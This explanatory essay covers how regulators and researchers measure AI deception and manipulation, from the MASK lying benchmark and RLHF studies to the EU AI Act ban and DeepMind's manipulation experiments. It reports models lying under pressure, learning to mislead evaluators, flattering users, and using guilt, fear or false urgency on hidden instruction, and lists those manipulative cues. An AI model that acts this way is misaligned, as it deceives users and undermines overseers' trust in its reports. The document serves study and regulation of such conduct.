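Subtracting the control group's rate can change a result considerably. In *CytoSport v. Vital Pharmaceuticals*, a trademark case from 2009, 51.9 per cent of the test group were confused, but so were 26.5 per cent of the control group. The net figure was 25.4 per cent, about half of what the survey would have reported without a control group. American courts have excluded or discounted surveys for lacking one.

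Surveys still leave room for judgement. In one dispute over a shampoo commercial, 900 women had each tried only one shampoo, but a competitor claimed that viewers would think each had compared several. The competitor's survey asked how many "different brands" each woman had tried, and four of the five answers it offered were higher than one. About 95 per cent of those who answered chose two or more. In another case, an expert concluded from open-ended answers that 43 per cent of people thought an orange juice advertisement portrayed the juice as freshly squeezed. The judge counted the same answers and found no more than 15 per cent.

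Surveys are also harder to use for chatbots because a chatbot writes a new reply for each user, and a survey about one reply is weak evidence about the rest. Millions of people may see the same advertisement, so one survey can establish how they understand it. An investigator could draw a random sample of chatbot replies, but someone would have to write a suitable control version of each. Surveys are more practical when many replies share a fault, such as reporting trial results without the comparison group.

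### Two cases involving AI products

In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises and drafts clinical notes. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Healthcare Dive reported that Paxton called the company's error rates "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals.

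According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, Pieces must either clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement was voluntary, so no court decided who was right.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the severe error rate was below 1 per 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding a severe error, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The result would also depend on the definition of "severe". If Pieces counted invented allergies but not omitted ones, the advertised rate could be correct and still mislead a hospital. Requiring the company to explain its metrics was therefore a sensible remedy, though it does not establish that the software is accurate.

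The Texas case concerned what a company said about its AI system, but companies can also be liable for what a system tells customers. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, mention a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not need to determine whether the chatbot "knew" the correct policy.

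### When a chatbot could pass for a human

The FTC has long dealt with advertising that is hard to recognize as advertising. In a policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, the FTC (2016) applied the same test of reasonable consumers and material effects. Several American states have since adopted rules specific to chatbots.

If a business uses a chatbot in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human, a 2025 Maine law requires it to tell the consumer clearly that they are not. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, applies under a similar condition. An older California law covers bots in general, but only if someone uses them intending to mislead people about their artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

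Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this when the customer clearly asks whether they are talking to a human or a machine. Members of licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in some high-risk interactions.

Utah's main rule is the easiest to check. An inspector can put the question to a chatbot in 200 different ways and count the false or evasive answers. Under the Maine and California rules, the inspector also needs to know what a reasonable person would believe, which depends on how the operator has set up the chatbot.

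*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) shows how much a test result can depend on the instructions given to the model. Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which one was human. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of cases when it was told to adopt a human persona, but in only 36 per cent when it was not. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23 per cent.

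These percentages are only indirect evidence on the legal question. The participants knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it, while a shopper may never consider that they could be talking to one. On the other hand, a shopper sees a company website and perhaps a robot icon. A better test would show people the actual service, with and without a notice, and ask who they thought they were talking to.

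Most operators don't need such a test, because they can display a notice to everyone. Utah encourages this by protecting businesses from enforcement if their chatbot clearly discloses what it is at the start and throughout the interaction. A vague trigger causes little trouble when compliance is this easy. But the notice only addresses whether the chatbot passes as human, so a shopper who knows that "Anna" is software can still draw the wrong conclusion from the trial result.

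### How a test for lying works

Developers have a practical reason to distinguish errors from lies, even though consumer law can ignore the difference. Giving the model better information might correct an error, but it would not help if the model already gives the right answer in other circumstances.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, created a fixed test that separates the two. It contains 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public, and works in three steps:

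1. The testers elicit a belief by asking the model a neutral factual question three times. For yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
2. In a separate prompt, the testers apply pressure by giving the model a reason to state something false. They might tell it to act as a sales agent who has to reassure customers, for example.
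3. An AI judge extracts the factual claim from each answer, and a program compares them. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the model has lied. If the belief contradicts the facts, the model is inaccurate.

In the sleep-aid example, a model has lied if it says the product can cause dizziness when asked neutrally but denies this when acting as a sales agent, whereas a model that gives the wrong number of tablets both times has made an error.

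The models that Ren and colleagues tested in early 2025 are now old, but their results explain why researchers began to measure honesty separately. Lie rates for ten prominent models ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but they also tended to have lower honesty scores, with a correlation of −0.60. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings match exactly, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.)

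The second correlation may not mean that larger models are more inclined to lie. Under this definition, a model can lie only where it has a consistent belief, and larger models answer more consistently. Suppose a small model has a belief on 50 of 100 questions and contradicts 25 of them, while a large model has a belief on 90 and contradicts 36. The large model has the higher lie rate, 36 per cent against 25, although it contradicts a smaller share of its beliefs, 40 per cent against 50.

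Honesty scores also depend on how evasive answers are counted. Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as the share of examples without a lie, so refusing to answer does not lower it. A model that lies in 20 of 100 examples, answers honestly in 30 and evades the question in 50 would score 80 per cent. If only honest answers counted, it would score 30 per cent. A regulator would have to choose between these measures, and the right choice depends on whether the duty is to avoid misleading people or to inform them.

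Ren and colleagues checked the method in two ways. The automated results matched human labels in 86.4 per cent of 150 examples. In a follow-up without the pressure, GPT-4o's reports of whether it had lied matched the results in 83.6 per cent of cases. The first check is more useful, since a model's account of its behaviour is not independent evidence. An error rate of nearly 14 per cent is acceptable for comparing models whose scores are far apart, but too high for deciding whether a company had stayed below a legal limit of, say, 5 per cent.

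MASK also covers only part of a duty not to mislead users. It excludes omissions, and it builds the intention to deceive into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each answer. In some scenarios the user asks the model to write false material for other people, so a model that complies may help deceive the public without misleading its user.

### Honesty results from 2026

Recent results still vary widely between models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives MASK honesty scores of about 45 per cent for Code World Model, a programming model from Meta, and for most of the other models compared, but 88.3 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a MASK-based experiment from 2025 in which about 83 per cent of models yielded to pressure. Honesty differed greatly between model families in that experiment, and larger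 models and better reasoners were not always more honest.

Developers can raise the scores without retraining a model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three methods of shifting a model's internal signals towards honesty while it writes. The methods raised the MASK score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent. The gains were largest for known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for statistics.

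Editing the model itself had an even larger effect on a narrower test. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) tested a Llama model instructed to lie in answer to 100 questions. The unedited model made clear false claims 68.4 per cent of the time, compared with 55.7 per cent after a prompt to be honest and 8.3 per cent after the edit. The rate of correct answers rose from 32 to 92 per cent.

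The same research is a reason to be cautious about the word "lie". The researchers used different kinds of falsehood to choose which weights to edit. Across five models, edits based on orders to lie reduced lying by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 22.2 points for edits based on falsehoods in fiction and 18.3 for edits based on falsehoods presented as mistakes. If the edits had removed a specific intention to deceive, one would expect those based on orders to lie to work best. Instead, the edits seem to make the models less likely to write falsehoods of any kind. This is good for users, but it gives little support to a legal test that depends on what the model intended.

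It is also unclear how well MASK predicts behaviour in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models that process both images and text with their success as impostors in a game of social deception, and found no statistically significant relationship. But with only 12 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.58 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Success in the game also depends on skill, whereas MASK measures how often a model makes false statements under pressure.

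### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

MASK applies pressure through prompts. Training that rewards answers people approve of can create a different problem, because evaluators can reward only what looks right to them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They gave evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. The training made the models no better at the tasks but better at convincing the evaluators. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

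This is direct evidence that the models misled people, because the experiment measured what people believed as well as what the models wrote. A model can mislead people without intending to, since training reinforces whatever wins approval. The size of the effect may depend on the time limit. Evaluators with an hour and the right tools would probably catch more mistakes, but many ordinary users spend less than 3 minutes on an answer.

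*Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al., 2025) later also found that RLHF increased several kinds of statement made with little regard for truth, including true statements selected to give a false impression. The study relied largely on an AI judge, so it is weaker evidence about what readers believed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

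### Is accuracy a good substitute?

Since honesty and belief are hard to measure, regulators might require accuracy instead. Li and colleagues point out that data protection authorities in the UK, Sweden and elsewhere already emphasise accuracy in their guidance on generative AI, and that developers use it to advertise new models. But Li and colleagues object that accurate answers can still oversimplify, flatter the user or suggest a consensus that does not exist. They also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which a more accurate system may do more harm because users trust it more and check it less.

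The first objection is sound, because the 80 per cent figure for the sleep aid would pass any fact-check. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators accepted more false answers even though the models' accuracy had not fallen.

The paradox is possible, but it has limits. The number of false answers that users believe equals the total number of false answers times the share that users fail to catch. The invented figures below show how these two factors interact.

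| Chatbot | False answers per 1,000 | Share that users catch | False answers believed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Slightly more accurate | 80 | 10% | 72 |
| Much more accurate | 20 | 10% | 18 |

A small gain in accuracy can leave users worse off if they become much less careful. But once the chatbot gives fewer than 50 false answers per 1,000, users cannot believe more false answers than before, even if they stop checking. The remaining errors could still be more serious, and the calculation does not count true statements that mislead. Li and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not estimate how much trust rises with accuracy, so it is hard to say how often the paradox occurs.

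Accuracy is a reasonable test for claims such as the number of tablets in a pack. It would also catch one of the worst cases that Li and colleagues cite, in which ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian user that he had murdered his children. For claims that are true but incomplete, a regulator could have reviewers look for recurring omissions in a sample of real conversations, then run a controlled survey on the most common ones. A survey would not settle every case of improper influence, because a system can manipulate people without giving them false beliefs.

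## The EU ban on manipulative AI and the experiments that measure manipulation

A savings app's chatbot might steer customers towards a risky fund because the operator earns commission on it. It might tell a customer that inflation is eating into her savings, that most people her age have already invested, and that a caring parent wouldn't wait. If the first two statements are true, a test for false beliefs would not detect a problem, because the third is an opinion. She may still move her money because she feels guilty and rushed.

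Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation of this kind. Since 2 February 2025, companies may not market or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
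4. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Authorities can fine an offender up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main guide to the ban's wording is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). It is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Because the fines are high, the Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly. The Commission also says there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

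### Which techniques count

The Act defines none of the three techniques, which is a fair criticism of it. The European Commission tries to make up for this with descriptions and examples.

Subliminal techniques influence people through signals they do not consciously notice, such as briefly flashed images. These techniques are the easiest to test for, because an inspector can record the system's output and measure how long each image stays on the screen.

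Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. Surveys with a control group, like those used in consumer cases, could supply much of the evidence. But the Commission says that a chatbot that gives false information only incidentally may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users about its limits and built in safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor used for sensitive matters such as health.

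"Purposefully manipulative" is the most disputed term. If it required the software itself to have a purpose, nobody could prove that purpose. Lasser-Chere and colleagues raised a similar objection. The European Commission avoids most of this difficulty by including techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. No human needs to have intended the manipulation, since a model may learn it, for example, from training data full of manipulative writing or because human evaluators rewarded it. An authority could therefore use the operator's instructions to the model, the training records and a count of manipulative phrases in the model's replies as evidence.

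The guidelines then bring back some of the uncertainty. If the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely significant harm, the system does not count as purposefully manipulative. The Commission gives no frequency at which behaviour stops being incidental. An operator whose chatbot appeals to guilt in 1 of every 1,000 replies could plausibly use this defence, and one whose chatbot does so in 300 could not, but it is unclear whether the defence would hold at 20.

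An authority also has to distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. In the Commission's view, persuasion is open about its aims and gives people accurate information, while manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense. Two savings apps could therefore send the same message about inflation but be treated differently under the law because only one had disclosed its commission to customers, so a transcript of the conversation would not be enough to tell them apart.

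### Proving an effect on someone's decision

According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, the Commission's first proposal for the ban covered only systems intended to modify behaviour. Amendments added systems that have this effect without being intended to. This makes proof much easier, since an authority does not need evidence, such as internal e-mails, that a company meant to manipulate customers.

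The authority can also act before behaviour has changed. The European Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which a practice need only be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. For the AI Act, the average consumer is replaced by an average member of the group that the system targets. The Commission notes that the consumer-law test is not statistical, so nobody has to show that a certain percentage of people were affected. A survey could persuade an authority, but no particular result would settle the case.

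The average person is a poor standard if every user receives a different message. For personalised manipulation, the guidelines allow authorities to examine the effect on specific individuals instead. This is sensible, but it requires many separate inquiries rather than one survey.

To make an informed decision, a person needs to understand the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the system might affect their behaviour. An investigator could test this understanding by asking customers to name the risky fund's main danger. If 80 per cent of those who had read a neutral leaflet could do so, but only 50 per cent of those who had talked to the chatbot could, the chatbot would probably have impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines do not specify how large the gap must be.

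The fourth condition depends on what a customer would have done without the chatbot. Nobody can observe this for an individual, but a randomised experiment can estimate it for a group. If 30 per cent of customers buy the fund after talking to the chatbot and 20 per cent buy it after reading the leaflet, the chatbot changed the decision of about 10 in every 100 customers, though the experiment cannot identify which 10.

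The guidelines extend beyond people's decisions to cover subliminal influence on their values and opinions. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, calls this criterion "highly subjective" and expects it to be particularly hard to apply. A gradual change in someone's values may have many causes and, unlike a purchase, may leave no record.

### How much harm is significant

The last condition excludes most everyday manipulation. The European Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and asks authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A well-being chatbot that urges users to exercise without rest or water could fall under the ban if a heart attack is a foreseeable result. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking would not, because the benefit to their health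 outweighs the temporary discomfort.

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective. The Commission acknowledges that EU consumer law has no comparable threshold, but replies that manipulation below the threshold is still subject to other laws, including consumer law and a ban on deceptive interface designs on online platforms. The high threshold therefore limits when the largest fines apply, but manipulation below it can still be illegal.

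This reply works less well for small harms to many people. Suppose a chatbot manipulates two million customers into spending €5 each on something useless. The total loss is €10 million, and the number of people affected is a factor under the guidelines. But the guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", and a loss of €5 hardly qualifies. Consumer law would suit this case better.

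For harm that has not yet occurred, the authority also considers whether the company could have foreseen it and taken measures to prevent it. The evidence then includes the company's risk assessments and test results, and the complaints it has received. In practice, part of the ban works like the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Crum favour, because a company's precautions help determine whether its product is legal.

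### The separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. The harm must again be significant, but an authority need not show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission reasons that these people are already less able to protect themselves. Its examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products in poor neighbourhoods.

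The list of vulnerabilities is narrow. Loneliness does not qualify because anyone may experience it. Exploiting it could still breach Article 5(1)(a), however. A system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically count as exploiting them. That changes if the company knows about the unlawful discrimination and the likely harm and does nothing about them.

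Records of who received which message could be good evidence here. If a lender's chatbot offers an expensive loan to 40 per cent of customers in debt and 5 per cent of otherwise similar customers without debt, the chatbot is probably making use of their situation. An authority could establish this without questioning customers, but it would still have to prove the harm.

### Enforcement since August 2026

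The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents, run evaluations and issue fines. Providers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation among other large-scale risks. National authorities supervise most other systems. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* adds that the Commission has introduced tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

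*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that, shortly before these powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". None of these reports mentions a fine or decision under Article 5(1)(a) or (b), though authorities may have opened cases without announcing them. Companies trying to understand the European ban have mainly the Commission's hypothetical examples, whereas the FTC can point to many decided cases when it explains what "deceptive" means.

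The EU has since drafted two new bans that are more testable. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry, explains that from 2 December 2026 Article 5 also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A provider breaches these bans if such output is the system's intended purpose, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

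"Adequate" remains vague, but inspectors can try to reproduce the output under legally controlled conditions. They cannot test for manipulation this way, because the prohibited result is a change in a person's behavior.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on 10,101 people

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that change directly. They ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants came from online platforms that pay people for small tasks. The model was Gemini 3 Pro, so the company was testing its own product.

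Each experiment followed the same steps:

1. Participants rated their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for instance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one.
2. About a third of them, the control group, read six digital flip cards that favoured one side.
3. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In one group, the model had a hidden goal of promoting one side, with instructions not to deceive anyone or make up information. In the other, its instructions also told it to use specific manipulative techniques.
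4. Everyone rated their position again.
5. Participants received two offers to act on their view. One was to sign a petition or consult an adviser, and the other was to give up or risk part of a small cash bonus.

The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who had started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale. The table gives the belief and money results as percentages, calculated from the published participant counts.

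| Outcome | Flip cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested an extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had the largest effect in finance, where it influenced both what people believed and how they used real money. In public policy, it changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but the increase in donations was too small to rule out chance. In health, it had no clear effect on what people did.

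Akbulut and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak health results. The flip cards in those experiments looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which made them a harder baseline for the model to beat. Participants also found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Whatever the reason, an authority could not use the finance results to judge a health chatbot, or the health results to judge a finance chatbot.

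The control group read flip cards that were also one-sided, so all of these figures estimate how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The model's influence may have been greater when compared with balanced information. The figures also do not separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. A participant may have switched funds because the model frightened her or because it explained the funds well, which is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

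### Why more manipulation did not reliably mean more influence

The researchers also counted how often the model behaved manipulatively. This is its propensity, as distinct from its efficacy, which is how often it changes what people believe or do. After consulting specialists in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, they chose eight cues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
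- hostility towards another group;
- doubt about the person's surroundings, such as the news media;
- doubt about the person's own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

An AI judge looked for these cues in the public policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal.

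These are shares of replies, and a conversation contains several replies. If cues occurred independently in each reply, 84 per cent of five-reply conversations in the first group (1 − 0.697⁵) and 37 per cent in the second (1 − 0.912⁵) would contain at least one cue. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures. A legal limit on manipulative cues would have to specify whether it applied to replies or conversations.

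Despite the large difference in cues, the two groups of policy participants changed their beliefs and behaviour at similar rates. One reason may be that some cues put people off. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants were less likely to side with the model after it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to change their beliefs after it maligned another group or cast doubt on their surroundings. But these are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may also have appealed to guilt or fear because a participant was already resisting.

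Another possible reason is that most of the persuasion came from ordinary information. Earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of factual information in a model's replies affected persuasion more than personalisation or the model's size did. Both groups in the DeepMind study received plenty of arguments, so a few manipulative phrases may have added little.

The study could also have missed a modest effect. Suppose encountering a cue makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to strengthen her belief. The share of people who encountered a cue would have been about 47 percentage points higher in one group than in the other, so the groups would differ by only 4.7 points. With about 670 people in each group, the margin of error for that difference is roughly 5 points. The measured difference was 1.1 points, which is compatible with no effect or a small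 one.

Across finance and health, the instruction to manipulate made a clear difference to three of the four belief measures. For example, 55 per cent of participants changed their preferred supplement when the model had been told to manipulate, compared with 41 per cent when it had only a hidden goal. The researchers did not count cues in those conversations, so nobody knows which techniques were responsible. The instruction made no clear difference to what participants did in any subject.

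An authority should therefore not infer a system's effect from the number of manipulative phrases it produces, and a low count would not prove that the system is harmless.

### Why the results differed between countries

Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The British and American results were closer, with no clear difference in 7 of 12 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to sign, seek advice or give up money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

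Akbulut and colleagues did not test why the results differed between countries. Culture may be one reason, but the experiments also differed. Indian participants considered farm subsidies and a national minimum wage, while British participants considered high-speed rail and taxes on private schools. The funds and bonuses differed too. People who do paid online tasks may also be less typical of the general population in one country than in another.

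The comparison also combined the different groups within each country. It shows that Indian participants chose differently overall, but not how much more the model influenced choices than the flip cards did in each country. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign a petition whatever they had read. To find out whether people in one country are easier to manipulate, researchers would have to calculate the model's effect separately for each country and compare the effects.

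The ban applies in all 27 EU countries, but none of the experiments took place in any of them. The British results are not a reliable guide to how people in Poland or Portugal would respond.

### Can an AI judge recognise manipulation?

The figures of 30.3 and 8.8 per cent depend on the AI judge, which the researchers checked in several ways. In the first check, it correctly classified 94.8 per cent of a set of clear examples that two to five university experts had labelled.

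They then built a harder set of up to 100 replies for each cue, all flagged by an earlier version of the judge. Two people labelled each reply. The judge's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, and its precision (the share of flagged replies in which people also saw the cue) was 69.9 per cent. If precision were that low in ordinary conversations, only about 6 of the 8.8 per cent would be real cues, though the judge would also have missed some.

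Finally, experts labelled a small sample of the hard replies. Akbulut and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like Cohen's kappa. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the AI judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. The researchers interpret the experts' higher agreement with the judge as a sign that it has learned a more stable concept of manipulation than laypeople have.

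That is a generous reading of 0.15, which is still close to chance. Agreement is bound to be lower on cases chosen for their difficulty, and the sample was small, but these are the cases a company would contest. An AI judge can find a line like "buy within the hour or lose your place" in a million conversations, but even experts may disagree about whether "a caring parent wouldn't wait" is manipulative.

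### Tests that need no human participants

Developers can use benchmarks to avoid the expense of experiments. DarkBench, an early example published by Kran and colleagues in 2025, tests single replies for manipulative design patterns, such as flattery and attempts to keep the user in the conversation. Later benchmarks test several exchanges, and some use a second AI model to play the user.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that a benchmark cannot measure whether a manipulation attempt succeeds, because it succeeds only if a human changes their mind. Simulated users can also alter the count of attempts. In the policy conversations in their own study, the judge found many more cues when an AI model played the participant.

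| Instructions to the model | Replies with a cue, human participants | Replies with a cue, simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative techniques | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the participant decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. For example, some had instructions to resist or challenge the model's suggestions, which may have led the model to apply more pressure. The order of the results stayed the same, so simulated conversations could help a developer see whether a new version of a model is more manipulative than the last. The simulations would be a poor basis for a legal limit such as 10 per cent, because the model with a hidden goal would pass with real people and fail with simulated ones.

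Simulations also allow tests that would be unethical with people, since no human reads the replies. They provide a comparison that the human experiments lacked. The rate of 1.9 per cent suggests that the model rarely used these cues when it was not instructed to persuade anyone.

### How much of the ban the experiments can prove

The DeepMind experiments provide evidence for some parts of Article 5(1)(a) and very little for others.

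| Part of the ban | What the experiments measured | What an authority would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Eight cues in policy conversations | A limit for "incidental" behaviour, and tests for subliminal signals |
| Objective or effect | The effect of goals that the researchers had written | The goals and effects of the product as sold |
| Impaired ability to decide | Participants' opinions of the model | Tests of what users understood |
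| A decision not otherwise taken | Differences from the flip-card group | A comparison with an honest version of the same chatbot |
| Significant harm | Nothing | Evidence of losses, injury or illness |

For the opinions in the third row, participants rated the model's balance and objectivity from 1 to 5. When the model had a hidden goal and was instructed to argue for one side, the average rating was 3.70 for policy and 3.56 for finance, both above the midpoint, but 2.48 for health. Many participants in policy and finance apparently did not notice the bias, which is relevant to whether they could make an informed decision. However, the ratings do not prove that they misunderstood their options.

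An authority could close the gap in the fourth row by adding another group to the experiment. Some customers would use the chatbot as sold, while others would use a version that discloses the operator's commission and avoids pressure. The difference in their purchases would measure how much the questionable techniques added to the effect of ordinary persuasion. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, the authority would need about 1,570 people in each group.

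Significant harm is much harder to measure, because researchers are not allowed to cause it deliberately. Akbulut and colleagues limited the stakes to small bonuses and used less serious outcomes as a warning sign. They argue that small individual harms could add up to a large harm to society. That may be true, but their measures do not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In some finance conversations the model promoted the safer fund, and a participant who followed its advice counted as influenced even if the choice was good for her.

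Serious harm may also be too rare for an experiment to detect. In all, 6,812 participants talked to the model. Even if all of them had been free to make real decisions and none had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still have been as high as 3 in 6,812, or about 440 per million users.

Researchers can instead estimate harm from the decisions people make. The risky fund in the study could lose 25 per cent in a bad year, and the safer one 2 per cent. If a chatbot persuades someone to put 60 per cent of her $1,000 in the risky fund instead of 30 per cent, her loss in a bad year grows from $89 to $158. On savings of €50,000, she would lose an additional €3,450. Her possible gain also grows, so whether the advice harmed her depends on how soon she needs the money and how much risk she can afford. An experienced financial adviser could judge this from her circumstances,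 but researchers could not judge it from the study's measures.

Data from actual use would be better evidence. The European Commission allows authorities to consider information about a system's real-life impact, which could include complaints, account records and medical reports. A company with a savings app could introduce its chatbot to a random half of its customers and compare the two groups' losses after a year. This would be ethical only if the company had no reason to expect serious harm, and it would discover any harm only after customers had suffered it. Before a launch, authorities will have to rely on estimates and on the company's own precautions.

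## Emotional dependence and suicide risk: the laws on companion chatbots

The EU's ban on manipulative AI applies only if significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely. A chatbot that makes a lonely teenager feel guilty about logging off would often not meet that threshold. Several American states have passed laws aimed at this behaviour in companion chatbots, AI systems that people talk to as they would to a friend, partner or confidant. The laws also require operators to respond when a user talks about suicide. Legislators acted after families sued chatbot companies over the self-harm or deaths of their children.

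Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve state laws on companion chatbots in September 2026. The New York, California and Hawaii laws were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The twelve laws mainly address emotional dependence and suicidal intent, which are states of mind that a chatbot has to infer from little more than the user's words.

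### Which chatbots the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Whether a system can meet those needs depends on the user as much as on the software, since a lonely person may find company in a homework helper.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead define a companion by the software's behaviour. It remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. An inspector with a test account could check for all three within a week. The system must also be designed to simulate a human-like relationship, which an operator would find hard to deny if its product did all three things.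 However, an operator could arguably escape these laws by switching off the unprompted questions and keeping everything else that makes its chatbot absorbing.

Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader laws which, according to Tobey and colleagues, cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". That would include general-purpose assistants. Most of the twelve laws exempt customer service bots and other narrow tools.

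### From timed notices to "clinical best practices"

The duties range from wording that a stopwatch can test to wording that only a clinician could apply.

| Wording | Example | What an inspector can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed notice | Hawaii: hourly reminders for minors, unless a disclaimer is always visible | The time and text of each notice | When a pause ends a "continuous" interaction |
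| Reasonable measures | Oregon: prevent messages that make a minor feel guilty for leaving | Safeguards, test results and transcripts | How many failures are tolerable |
| Industry standards | Connecticut: measures against manipulating minors must "meet or exceed" them | What other companies do | Which standards count |
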